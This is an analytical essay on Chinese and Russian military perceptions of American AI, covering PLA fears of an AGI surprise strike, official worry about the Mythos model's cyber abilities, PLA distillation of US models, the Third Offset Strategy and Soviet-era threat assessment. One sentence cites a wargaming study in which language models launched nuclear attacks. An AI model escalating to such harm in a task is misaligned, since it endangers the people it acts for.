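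Takagi sums up the PLA's thinking in the phrase "first-class armies design war, second-class armies respond to war". This helps to explain why a military that thinks it is behind would bet on an unproven technology in the hope of changing the contest to one it can win. Takagi does not say whether the bet will succeed, and his historical examples include both a failure and a success. Air-power theorists of the 1920s thought that bombing alone could win wars, and the Second World War proved them wrong. But German officers were developing their ideas about armoured warfare in the same decade, when tanks were still primitive, and in 1940 Germany quickly beat France, which had more and better tanks.

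One problem with Takagi's conclusion is that he treats the newspaper's many contributors as a single person who weighed the risks and decided to go ahead. The people who wrote about the dangers may have disagreed with the people who wrote about horse manure. Hu Xiaofeng, at least, wrote more than one article, so readers can compare his views across them.

### From falling behind to surprise attack

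In January 2025, *PLA Daily* published an article on AGI by Rong Ming and Hu. They wrote that many people thought current AI could only improve existing weapons. They expected AGI to be far more disruptive, mainly because it would speed up scientific and technical progress. They wanted readers to study AGI closely to avoid falling behind, and wrote that one of the first things to consider was how to guard against "an adversary's AGI surprise strike".

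In 2016 Hu worried that a war might start before the PLA was ready. By 2025 he and Rong worried that AGI might make a sudden attack possible. They reasoned that if AGI favours attack over defence, the best defence is to strike first, which increases the risk of war. They presented this as a danger and did not recommend striking first.

The article does not name the adversary, but many of its ideas come from the West. It refers to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and a wargaming study, which it attributes to Cornell University, in which language models launched nuclear attacks. Western writing about AI can evidently shape PLA fears even when it is unrelated to American military plans.

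Rong and Hu also warned that nobody has practical experience of AGI in war, which makes it easy to overestimate an adversary. That caution applies to their own fear of a surprise strike. The article's English translator found no visible follow-up to it, and noted that PLA writing on AI in 2025 and 2026 moved towards practical questions, such as how to use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. American analysts still disagree about whether Beijing is pursuing AGI at all.

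### Mythos, the model Beijing cannot get

In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were increasingly worried about the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to a Ukrainian account of the report, InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), the officials saw such models as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic refused China access for ordinary purposes. Stan (2026), in *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos*, contrasted this private anxiety with China's public campaign for cheap, open AI.

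Bloomberg's report warrants some caution because of its anonymous sources and its timing. Xi was due to visit the United States on 24 September, and both governments expected to hold talks on AI before then. Chinese officials who wanted access or concessions had a reason to make their worries known. Beijing was also preparing possible sanctions in case Washington acted against Chinese AI companies, although the sources said it planned no immediate action.

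In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made a similar complaint under his own name. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen wrote that some countries and organizations could now find software flaws quickly and in large numbers, and link them into complete attacks. He considered this a serious risk to China's critical information infrastructure, but did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

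Chen's article listed six major risks from AI, and the first was political. He warned that hostile forces were using generative AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation. Even though he singled out two American models, he put the threat to the party's hold on power first. As a spy chief, he also has an interest in emphasizing threats.

Others had made similar technical points, however. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that advanced models could reshape cyber operations within months. Reports of software flaws have since reached record levels, but Martin noted that cyberattacks had not risen in proportion.

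A cyberattack fits Hu's argument better than most uses of AI. If an enemy used unknown flaws to shut down the PLA's networks at the start of a war, the PLA might have only hours to respond. Mythos is harder for Chinese experts to judge than AlphaGo was. DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in a scientific journal, and Hu and his co-authors explained it to Chinese readers within the year, but Anthropic keeps Mythos closed. Officials who cannot test a model have to rely on what others say about it, and may overestimate or underestimate its danger.

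### Learning from American models

Chinese military researchers worry about American models but have also been using them. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, many of which describe distillation. In this technique, researchers collect a powerful "teacher" model's answers to many questions and train a smaller "student" model to imitate them. The student needs much less computing power and can run on a closed military network.

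In one paper, researchers from PLA Unit 96941 had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on them. According to Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, they reported no significant difference between the two models' summaries in accuracy, completeness or concision. Reuters described the code as sensitive, which is puzzling, since the researchers said they trained their own model because outside ones were unsuitable for classified material. Reuters called Unit 96941 an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit, while Cheung thought it might belong to the PLA Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles.

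Researchers at Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police used another OpenAI model, InstructGPT. They had it write eight answers to each question and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They said this greatly improved their own model. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for a program that sorts text. They suggested the program could help monitor social media.

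None of these three projects was a weapon. Reuters did find papers on drones and target recognition, including one about a model that would let drones analyse live video after losing contact with their operators. But distillation is common in the AI industry and can use any model as the teacher, and Reuters does not say that the teacher models in those papers were American. The total of more than 80 papers and patents is therefore not a count of military systems built on American AI.

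The published work is also out of date. Cheung, a fellow at the Jamestown Foundation who analysed more than 60 of the papers, estimates that Chinese journals publish experiments one to two years after they take place. The PLA may well have done more since. Cheung considers reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model goes through before it answers, the most valuable capability to copy. It is very expensive to develop and is where American laboratories lead most clearly. Cheung nevertheless concluded that Western models did not play a decisive role in Chinese AI. Beijing rejects the American accusations and says that US firms have engaged in similar practices.

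American technology can also reach the PLA indirectly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reviewed PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese developers. The developers had trained many of these models on American-designed chips, and some had reportedly distilled American models. The PLA very likely used models from Meta and OpenAI in its intelligence tools, according to Recorded Future (2025).

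Distillation gives the PLA some reason to be less afraid. It makes following much cheaper than leading, so a laggard in AI may be able to recover lost ground, contrary to what Hu expected in 2016. It is less useful for overtaking the leader, because a student model mostly learns what its teacher model can already do. It also requires access to the teacher. Anthropic says it does not sell access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. The papers show that some researchers got hold of Claude 3 Haiku anyway, but that was one of Anthropic's smaller models. Mythos, the model that worries Beijing most, is much harder to learn from.

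## How the Third Offset Strategy of 2014 entered Chinese planning

An offset strategy makes up for an opponent's advantage by means other than matching it. The Pentagon hoped to counter Chinese and Russian advantages this way with the Third Offset Strategy. It was called the third because it followed two earlier American efforts directed at the Soviet Union.

In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground troops as the United States and its key allies, according to *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021). President Dwight Eisenhower thought that tripling American forces in Europe would cripple the economy, so he relied on nuclear weapons, including small ones for the battlefield, to deter an invasion. This threat became less convincing as the Soviet nuclear arsenal grew, because using nuclear weapons to stop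 a tank army would have risked a nuclear attack on American cities.

By the 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in nuclear weapons and was adding thousands of modern tanks. Defense Secretary Harold Brown and his research chief, William Perry, wanted to destroy Soviet tank armies before they reached the front, using conventional weapons accurate enough to replace nuclear ones. Under a programme called Assault Breaker, engineers combined an airborne radar, a ground station to process its data, and missiles carrying guided anti-tank munitions, and demonstrated the system on a small scale in 1982. Soviet generals called such a system a "reconnaissance-strike complex" and thought it could rival tactical nuclear weapons. The 1991 Gulf War then persuaded armies around the world that guided weapons worked, although these made up only 8 per cent of the conventional weapons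 the Americans used, according to *Beating the Americans at Their Own Game* (2019), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS).

Nobody used the term "First Offset" in Eisenhower's time. Gentile and colleagues found that Pentagon leaders later described the history as a series of offsets, partly to win support for the third. They also note that because the Warsaw Pact never invaded, nobody knows whether the first two offsets would have worked against it.

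### From robotics to AI

Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the new strategy on 15 November 2014 at a defence forum in California. He said China and Russia had been investing heavily in longer-range missiles, submarines, and cyber and electronic weapons to blunt America's technological edge. Breaking Defense's *Hagel Lists Key Technologies For US Military; Launches ‘Offset Strategy’* (2014) reported that the Pentagon would look for breakthroughs in "robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data, and advanced manufacturing". Hagel also ordered more wargames and new concepts for fighting. His list did not include AI by name, although autonomous systems and big-data analysis both depend on it.

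AI became central to the strategy over the following year. Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary in charge of the effort, told the same forum in 2015 that a Pentagon advisory panel believed AI and autonomy had reached an "inflection point", though its members could not prove it. According to the Department of Defense transcript *Reagan Defense Forum*, Work described five building blocks: machines that learn fast enough to deal with a cyberattack or an incoming missile, software that helps people make decisions, equipment such as wearable electronics for soldiers, crewed and uncrewed vehicles fighting together, and autonomous weapons. A single network would connect them all. Work called this the "reconnaissance strike complex of the 21st Century", borrowing the Soviet name for an American invention.

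Even people inside the Pentagon disagreed about what the strategy was, so Chinese readers were studying something the Americans had not finished defining. Gentile and colleagues found that some of the strategy's leaders, and sometimes Work himself, did not mind which technologies it used as long as the military had a plan for fighting with them.

### What Chinese readers saw in it

Chinese commentary began almost at once. Wood (2016), in *Chinese Perceptions of the “Third Offset Strategy”*, cites an article by Wang Peng and Shao Dan, professors at air force colleges, who doubted that the United States could keep its lead when technology spreads so easily. Wood dates the article to 15 November, which is probably slightly too early because it was already the 16th in China when Hagel spoke. In December the magazine *Modern Military* published Hu Xin's article "Hope or Fantasy". Early in 2015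 Ye Jianjun, a professor at a PLA academy, called the American initiative "Cold War thinking" in a journal linked to the Ministry of State Security.

Some of these readers connected the Third Offset with AI, but not all in the same way. On 28 January 2016, *PLA Daily* published an article by Pang Hongliang on the dawn of an "intelligentization military revolution". Elsa Kania, an American analyst, cites it in *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, published by The Strategy Bridge, to show that close study of the Third Offset had influenced the PLA's early thinking about AI. Pang's article appeared more than a month before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so that match cannot have been the source of his interest, though it may have influenced later readers.

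By contrast, Chen Liling and two colleagues at a state-owned missile company wrote in 2016 that the strategy's core was precision-guided weapons, which depended on electronic warfare. They thought that Russian jamming of Ukrainian GPS had pushed the Americans towards more intelligent systems. On this view, AI was mainly a remedy for jamming, since a weapon that loses its satellite signal has to navigate without it.

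Chinese newspapers and journals had published "hundreds of papers" on the strategy by early 2017, according to *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy* (Fan, 2017). Fan Gaoyue is a retired senior colonel and former chief specialist at the PLA's Academy of Military Science. His figure is well above the 140 articles in Zeng's collection on military AI. Most of the papers Fan had in mind must have covered other parts of the strategy or had titles that Zeng's search missed. The jump in Zeng's collection from 2015 onward therefore does not measure Chinese interest in the Third Offset, though some of the articles discuss it at length.

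Fan's summary covers spacecraft, undersea drones, hypersonic aircraft, missile defence and lasers. He mentions "smart weapons" and automation but never AI. A specialist could evidently study the Third Offset for two years without concluding that it was mainly about AI.

Fan had certainly absorbed American thinking, however. He wrote that the essence of the strategy was to shift the competition to areas where the United States has "fundamental long-term advantages". Perry had told Congress almost exactly the same thing about precision weapons in 1978. The phrase is distinctive enough to suggest that Fan took it from Perry, probably through a later American work that quoted him.

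### Did China copy the American AI plan?

The next American documents to attract Chinese attention came from the White House. On 12 October 2016 it released the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) and a companion plan for federal research. A third report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. All three were mainly civilian, but *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* records that many Chinese strategists took the October documents as a sign that Washington meant to make AI a national strategy.

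On 20 July 2017 China's State Council, its cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. That September, in the *Foreign Policy* article *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Kania and Gregory Allen wrote that a reader of both countries' documents could be forgiven for thinking that the Chinese drafters had the White House reports on their desks. The similarities they listed were long-term research funding, cooperation between government and industry, training for AI experts, action against AI's risks, and many specific details.

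Copying would have been legal, because the White House had placed its October report in the public domain and expressly allowed translation. It asked translators to send it a copy and to state that they were responsible for the accuracy of their version.

The table sets passages from that report beside passages on the same subjects from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) of the Chinese plan.

| Subject | White House, October 2016 | State Council, July 2017 |
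|---|---|---|
| Skills | A "skilled, diverse workforce", with computer science in schools | AI talent "far from meeting demand"; a stronger "high-end talent team" |
| Jobs | Retraining, and concern about a wider wage gap | "Transformation of employment structures" as a possible harm |
| Safety | "Justified confidence that unintended failures are unlikely" | "Safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI" |
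| Other countries | Monitoring abroad for "early warning of important changes" | Developed countries "trying to seize the initiative"; China must do so first |
| Role of the state | Research funding, and rules that do not slow innovation needlessly | "Concentrate forces to do major undertakings"; a core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 |
| Society | Justice, fairness and accountability in decisions about people | Tracking "group cognition and psychological changes" to help keep society stable |
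| Defence | Legal and ethical questions about weapons without direct human control | Civil-military integration, and AI to "elevate national defense strength" |

The two governments agree on skills, jobs and safety, but so would almost any government writing about AI in those years. Allen and Kania give similar examples. No phrase in the Chinese passages is so unusual that it must have come from Washington, although translation back into English could easily hide a borrowed one. The American research plan may match the Chinese text more closely than the general report does.

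The passages on the state, society and defence are much harder to trace to the White House. American officials did not set targets for the size of the AI industry or propose to monitor public mood. The State Council also wanted AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment. If its drafters took those ideas from America, the Third Offset is a more likely source than a civilian report.

China also issued an AI plan in May 2016, almost five months before the White House's first AI report. CSET has translated it as the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*. China's five-year science plan, issued that July, also called for breakthroughs in AI. In 2017, the State Council cited the May plan as part of the foundation it was building on.

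The dates of similar plans can be misleading. ChinaTalk noted that the United States and China released national AI action plans only 34 days apart in 2025. Beijing could hardly have drafted a plan for every ministry in response to the American one in that time. The nine months between the 2016 and 2017 plans left time for copying, but also for finishing work already under way.

The best evidence of American influence is the State Council's stated reason for acting. It wrote that the world's major developed countries were treating AI as a major strategy for competitiveness and security, and that China must therefore raise AI "to the national strategic level". It did not name the United States, but the White House had just published the most prominent example of such a strategy. American reports probably helped persuade Beijing to make AI a national priority when it did and gave the drafters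 a useful list of subjects, but it goes too far to say that China simply adopted America's plan.

### A trap, a hoax or a real competition

Fan found three readings of the Third Offset among Chinese researchers. Some thought it was a trap to draw China and Russia into an arms competition that favoured the United States. Others thought it was a hoax to hide American weaknesses. A third group took it at face value, as a competitive strategy to strengthen American technological superiority and protect the United States and its allies. Each reading would lead a planner to respond differently, though Fan did not match the readings with responses.

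Fan thought the previous offset had played a role in the collapse of the Soviet economy, and wrote that China and Russia would not "follow the track of the overturned cart". There was some basis for suspecting a trap meant to draw rivals into a costly race. The American strategist Andrew Marshall had argued in 1972 for driving up Soviet costs. In 2015 Work said he was quite content to have "fast followers trying to chase us". He also hoped that an authoritarian rival forced to adopt American methods would have to change its military and eventually its society, making war less likely. Work said this in public, so Chinese analysts did not have to guess at the motive.

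The Pentagon's budget made it plausible that the strategy was a hoax, in which case China could carry on with its own plans and save its money. Hagel himself warned that automatic spending cuts could take nearly $1 trillion over ten years, and Fan doubted that the department could pay for the strategy if the cuts continued. But a planner who dismissed the strategy would have missed a real change. Gentile and colleagues concluded that many of its ideas survived in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which treated China and Russia as competitors, though they thought it too early to tell whether the new technology had offset anything.

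Only planners who take the competition seriously have to decide whether to build what the Americans are building or find a way to defeat it. Fan's view was closest to theirs. He believed the United States was trying to stay superior, but out of anxiety about its relative decline, a more confident China and a resurgent Russia.

Fan also expected the strategy to struggle, because conditions had changed since the Cold War. China's economy was about two-thirds the size of America's, and the United States now had several possible opponents. Another of his reasons was that the Soviet Union had been roughly level with the United States in science and technology, whereas China was 20 to 30 years behind in areas such as semiconductors and commercial aircraft. That seems to support the opposite conclusion, since a strategy that relies on superior technology ought to work better against a rival that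 is further behind.

Fan forecast that China would respond with asymmetric methods rather than "tit for tat". It would leave the Americans to their methods while "I do my things in my way", which echoes Mao Zedong's advice to fight in one's own way and let the enemy fight in his. China would develop the technologies it needed most, which he expected to include aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare.

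The Pentagon was investing in largely the same fields. Fan also expected China's spending to narrow the gap with the American military, which sounds much more like a race than his slogan does. He had some reason to sound reassuring, because he was writing in English for a University of California project that received US Army research money. His forecast makes most sense as a claim about how China would use these technologies.

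### When to copy and when to counter

China's anti-ship missiles are the clearest example of an asymmetric response. In 1996, after China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area. The PLA could not even track them, according to the CNAS paper. Matching them would have required carriers, aircraft, escorts and crews with years of practice, so the PLA invested instead in missiles that could threaten the ships from land. Wood cites these missiles as evidence that Chinese strategy does not simply imitate America's.

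Geography made this a sensible choice. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would have to bring much of its force across the Pacific, while China would be fighting near its own coast and would not need a carrier to keep American carriers away. In the interview *China's Competitive Strategy* (2019), Work said that the Chinese consistently try to build weapons with a longer range than American ones so that they can fire first.

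A missile can hit a moving ship only if someone finds the ship and passes its position to the launcher. To counter American carriers, the PLA was therefore copying the American network of satellites, radars and command links, much the same combination that the United States had tried out in Assault Breaker. Wood noted that in 2016 China was still catching up with Second Offset technologies, including satellite navigation and stealth aircraft.

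A military is likely to copy a rival when it needs to do the same job itself, and to counter when it only needs to stop the rival from doing it. A counter is attractive only if it is cheaper than what it defeats. The need to do the same job would also explain why China later acquired its own aircraft carriers. They do little to keep the US Navy away from Taiwan, but a country that wants to use force far from home needs them just as the United States does.

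The PLA's recent requests for AI fit this pattern. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied include decision-support software that does the same job as the American Maven system, and AI for use against American ships and satellites. US forces use satellites to pass information between sensors, commanders and weapons, so an attack on the satellites affects the whole network. Work and his co-author Greg Grant call this approach "systems destruction warfare" and consider it a central part of Chinese strategy.

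The choice is less sharp with AI than it was with carriers, because the same software can often do both jobs. A program that recognizes ships in satellite images can help the PLA protect its own fleet or sink another country's ships. Kania found a similar mixture in the PLA's work on drone swarms. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *China & the Third Offset*, the PLA had closely followed American swarm projects and wanted both "countermeasures and comparable capabilities". Fan was right that China would aim at American weak points, but China has also built a good deal of what the Americans were building.

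### Who moved first?

In the 2019 CNAS paper, Work and Grant argued that China had begun its own offset strategy in the 1990s. China wanted to make up for America's advantage in technology, rather than use technology to make up for an opponent's advantage in numbers. On this account, the Third Offset responded to a Chinese strategy that was already two decades old.

Work and Grant start the story in 1993, when President Jiang Zemin, with the Gulf War fresh in mind, told the PLA to prepare for "local wars under high technology conditions". The task became more urgent when the United States sent carriers toward Taiwan in 1996, and again when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Serbia, killing three Chinese citizens. Washington apologized and blamed wrong coordinates. Work and Grant write that the Chinese did not believe this, because they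 thought American targeting networks were too good to make such a mistake. If they are right, China's high opinion of American technology led it to see an accident as a deliberate attack.

Work and Grant describe a Chinese plan in three phases: fighting from a position of inferiority, reaching rough equality, and achieving superiority. They list five lines of effort, in which China would acquire foreign technology through espionage and civilian industry, attack the enemy's networks, strike first with long-range missiles, keep some weapons secret until war came, and lead the world in AI. Chinese military spending rose by at least 620 per cent in real terms between 1996 and 2015.

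No Chinese document sets out such a plan, which weakens this argument. Work and Grant admit that Chinese strategists do not explicitly describe their aims this way, and that the pattern is clearest in hindsight. The label came later, as it did for Eisenhower's "First Offset". China's economy was also growing very quickly in those years, so China could have afforded much of the extra spending without any grand strategy. *Is China Pulling Off Its Own 'Offset' Strategy?*, a review in The Diplomat, pointed out that stealth fighters and aircraft carriers suggest China had other priorities as well. Work was also the main advocate of the Third Offset, so he had an interest in presenting it as a response to someone else.

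His account is more than a later excuse, though, because Hagel gave Chinese and Russian modernization as the reason for the initiative when he announced it, and the missiles that worried him already existed. Chinese strategists could reply that China built those missiles in response to American carriers off Taiwan, and an American could answer that the carriers came because China was firing missiles near the island. Each side can present the other as the aggressor by choosing where to start the history. The weapons that impressed China in 1991 were developed for use against the Soviet Union, at a time when China was in effect an American partner.

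In the wider contest over the western Pacific, the Third Offset was at least partly a response to Chinese weapons, but in military AI the United States appears to have moved first. Hagel and Work were responding to missiles, submarines and electronic warfare, not to Chinese AI, and Chinese articles on military AI were still rare when Hagel spoke. The Diplomat's reviewer described AI as a recent addition to the Chinese strategy that Work and Grant had identified. China made AI a national priority in 2017, after Work had put it at the centre of American strategy.

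## Russia's fear of Western technical superiority

Two episodes from the late Cold War help explain how Moscow thinks about American AI today. In the first, the Soviet officers who coined the term "reconnaissance-strike complex" studied American weapons closely and grasped earlier than most Americans how American technology might change warfare. In the second, Soviet intelligence spent years looking for signs of a surprise attack that never came.

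### Marshal Ogarkov and the revolution in warfare

Soviet plans for a war in Europe relied on attacking in waves. The first wave would break through NATO's line, and others waiting far to the rear would advance through the gaps. The American work that led to Assault Breaker began in the mid-1970s and targeted those later waves. According to the chapter *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* (Adamsky, 2010), this work drew notice in Soviet military journals almost at once, and in 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise.

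Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977, called this new way to stop tanks a military-technical revolution, meaning that armed forces would have to fight and organize themselves differently to make use of the technology. In 1984 he predicted that such developments would "sharply increase" what non-nuclear weapons could do (quoted in Watts 2011). Ogarkov's circle also expected automated information processing to shorten the time between detecting a target and destroying it. Planners today hope for much the same from AI.

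Soviet officers were already discussing how science would change war before the new Western doctrines took shape, and they had identified two earlier revolutions, caused by mechanization and by nuclear weapons. American projects seemed to confirm their expectations and gave them much more material. Adamsky calls it an oversimplification to say that fear of American weapons alone produced the Soviet theory. In his view, the final idea required both the Soviets' own theory and their study of the West.

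The Americans then learned from the Soviets. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, recalled in his foreword to *The Military-Technical Revolution* (Krepinevich, 2002) that the United States had been laying the groundwork for the revolution while Soviet theorists, "rather than our own", worked out its long-term consequences. Because the Soviets seemed so worried, his office concluded that it would be useful to "intensify those concerns" by investing more in the weapons they feared. In 1991 he asked Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff, to find out whether the Soviets were right. Krepinevich's assessment, circulated in July 1992, strongly supported their main prediction. The Pentagon later spoke of a "revolution in military affairs", which was also a Soviet term.

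Marshall was writing ten years after the assessment and had an interest in presenting his office as far-sighted. But if his account is accurate, American officials intended some of the Soviet alarm. The Soviet military never put Ogarkov's ideas into practice, so Russian officers inherited a detailed theory of a military revolution that the United States had carried out.

### RYaN and the search for a first strike

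In May 1981 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, told a KGB conference that the United States was "actively preparing for nuclear war". The KGB, the Soviet Union's main security and intelligence service, began a worldwide effort to detect the preparations, which it called RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Schaefer, Jones and Fischer's *Forecasting Nuclear War* describes the effort using the files of the Stasi, the East German security service. Moscow told its officers abroad to watch blood banks, shelters and the people who would help decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A later catalogue listed 292 warning signs, including some about the White House car park.

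American technology was part of the reason. Pershing II missiles, due to arrive in West Germany in late 1983, had such short flight times that Soviet leaders feared a "decapitation" strike that would kill them or cut their communications before they could order a response.

The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American strength. American intelligence later learned that the model held about 40,000 weighted pieces of data on military, economic and political matters. The United States had a fixed score of 100. KGB analysts thought the Soviet Union would be safe from a first strike with a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the Soviet score had fallen to 45. If it dropped below 40, the KGB was to tell the leadership that it could no longer guarantee the country's security.

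The analysts had assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior. A fall in the Soviet score therefore counted as a rise in the danger of war, even if American plans had not changed. A bad year for the Soviet economy could move the score towards the danger line. More data could not correct this, because none of it tested the assumption. It is unclear how much the scores influenced Soviet leaders, and there is no sign that the military tied its war plans to the scores.

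The human reporting was unreliable for a different reason. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was secretly working for Britain, said that officers abroad had to send in alarming information "even if they themselves were skeptical of it". The reports alarmed headquarters, which demanded more. Some people in the system could see the danger, including Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service. In August 1984 he wrote that analysts must constantly check whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not".

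For years historians relied heavily on Gordievsky's account. Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) support his description of RYaN and show that fears of war reached the Politburo and the General Staff in the autumn of 1983. The Stasi files are weaker evidence for that autumn, since most are from 1984 or later, but they show that in April 1989, seven months before the Berlin Wall fell, KGB officers were still compiling monthly reports on the danger of a surprise attack.

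A modern AI system would process such reports far faster than the KGB could, but it would have the same difficulty if the people supplying its data wrote what their superiors expected.

### Hope of catching up and fear of new weaknesses

Katarzyna Zysk, a professor at the Norwegian Institute for Defence Studies, finds in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities* (2023) that hope and fear are the two main motives behind Russia's interest in military AI. Russian leaders hope that AI will narrow the gap between their forces and the West's. They accept that Russia, with its limited resources, would need a long time to match the United States and NATO weapon for weapon, so they look for technologies that might bring an advantage sooner. In 2021 Putin said AI could produce a breakthrough in hypersonic missiles, lasers and robots. The need has grown since then because Russia has lost so much equipment in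 Ukraine.

Russian officials also fear that AI will give their opponents new ways to hurt Russia. Some worry that an enemy with better AI could win a conflict before it openly begins. Others fear that AI could upset the nuclear balance and threaten Russia's existence. Zysk concludes that Moscow sees the pursuit of AI as a matter "of necessity" rather than choice.

Hope and fear are both reasons to spend money on AI, but they favour different purchases. A military that mainly hopes to close the gap will want better drones and missiles, while one that mainly fears new weaknesses will spend more on protecting command networks and nuclear forces. Russia is trying to do all of this, which fits Zysk's view that the two motives work together. It would also fit a military that wants funding for everything and uses whichever justification seems likely to succeed. Many of the relevant Russian strategy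 documents are secret, so Zysk's evidence consists largely of speeches, published plans and visible investments.

The fear is older than the current interest in AI. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, warned about Western precision weapons in the early 1980s. In a 2019 speech General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff, said that Russia's rivals were preparing to fight a "high-technology adversary", meaning Russia. According to the NATO Defense College, he expected the Americans to combine precision strikes from air, sea and space with protests inside the country.

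### What Russia made of the Third Offset

Kashin writes in *Russian Perspectives on the Third Offset Strategy* that the Russian defence ministry and arms industry watched the Third Offset closely. Russian researchers thought the Americans were responding mainly to China and only secondarily to Russia, but the authorities still wanted to know whether American breakthroughs might weaken nuclear deterrence. A technology that the Pentagon developed to use against Chinese missiles might also work against Russian ones.

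Vasily Kashin and Michael Raska described the Russian response in a 2017 report published by RSIS in Singapore. The first part was "countering the Third Offset Strategy with the First Offset Strategy". Russia would rely on nuclear weapons, as Eisenhower had, but to make up for inferior conventional technology rather than smaller conventional forces. The second part was a set of programmes that resembled the American ones but were narrower and smaller.

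The Russian government set up the Advanced Research Foundation in October 2012 as a counterpart to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that pays for risky research. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Rogozin had argued that after 20 years of stagnation, Russia would struggle to catch up with Western weapons by ordinary means. The American Foreign Policy Council lists the foundation among Russian and Chinese "knockoffs" of American institutions.

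Russia found it easier to copy DARPA's purpose than its methods. *Russian Perceptions of Military AI, Automation, and Autonomy* (Nadibaidze, 2022) puts the 2021 budget of the Russian foundation modelled on DARPA at $63 million, whereas DARPA spends billions of dollars a year. It also cites criticism that the foundation only supports ideas from elsewhere, while DARPA starts its own projects. Zysk found no evidence that Russian officials had considered how differently an American model of innovation might work under Russia's political, economic and legal systems.

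The foundation is a clear case of emulation, but it can't have been a response to the Third Offset, which Hagel announced two years later. Russia's most ambitious target for military robots also predates the announcement. In 2014 the defence ministry set a goal of making 30 per cent of Russia's combat power robotic, or at least partly autonomous, by 2025, and the Russian press reported it on 6 November, nine days before Hagel's speech. Moscow may have known about the American research long before Hagel named it, so American influence is still possible. But the Third Offset confirmed a course Russia had already chosen, much as American projects confirmed the ideas of Ogarkov's circle.

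Russia also looked beyond America for models. In 2018 its defence ministry opened ERA, a research town at Anapa on the Black Sea. The town's division into research clusters reportedly followed Chinese examples.

A 2021 study by the American research organization CNA, which Nadibaidze cites, listed developments in the United States, the general progress of technology, including civilian AI, and the war in Syria as influences on Russian planning after 2014. Russia tried out its unmanned systems in Syria with mixed results, including notable failures of the Uran-9, an unmanned tank. Also in 2021, Samuel Bendett, an American specialist on Russian military robots, and several colleagues found that most of Russia's unmanned vehicles were still in development and that people operated the rest by remote control. Russia was far from the 30 per cent target, at least if "robotic" meant machines that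 could act for themselves.

### What Putin's 2017 remark shows

On 1 September 2017, Putin told Russian students that AI was the future of all humanity and that whoever led in it would "become the ruler of the world". Analysts have since quoted the remark as proof that Russia is racing for supremacy in AI.

Putin's remark is better evidence of his interest in AI than of his policy. He was giving a talk to young people about science, and he announced no programme, budget or military aim. He also said that he would not want anyone to have a monopoly, and that Russia would share its knowledge if it became the leader. Russia did not adopt a national AI strategy until October 2019. The strategy, which the state-owned bank Sberbank had helped to draft, dealt mainly with the civilian economy and acknowledged that Russia was behind the United States and China.

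Putin's remark may have been about China rather than the United States. *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) mentions an argument by the French scholar Julien Nocetti that Putin was responding to China's national AI plan. The timing fits, since the State Council had issued the plan six weeks earlier. But the White House reports had also appeared within the previous year, and Putin named neither country.

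In 2020, Putin described AI as a military priority for countering American and NATO advantages, according to Puranen and Kukkola. In 2022, the defence ministry adopted a concept for using AI in the armed forces. Together, the statement and the decision are much stronger evidence of policy than Putin's earlier remark to students.

### Status, sovereignty and a shortage of soldiers

Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher on autonomous weapons, accepts that competition with the United States matters but thinks analysts rely on it too much to explain Russia's interest in military AI. Some of Russia's reasons are practical. The country has a very long border to patrol, much of it in the Arctic, where sensors and unmanned vehicles could replace some personnel. Its military had fewer people available to serve and a smaller budget than its main rivals. Machines could keep soldiers away from the front and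 do some of conscripts' work.

Prestige also matters to Russian leaders, who present AI as a successor to space exploration and nuclear weapons, achievements that made other countries treat Russia as a great power. Putin has called leadership in AI a question of Russia's place in the world. In 2021, which the government had named the Year of Science and Technology, Russia issued postage stamps showing robots, including the Marker, an unmanned ground vehicle built by the Advanced Research Foundation. Theories based only on military competition have trouble explaining the stamps, which add nothing to combat power.

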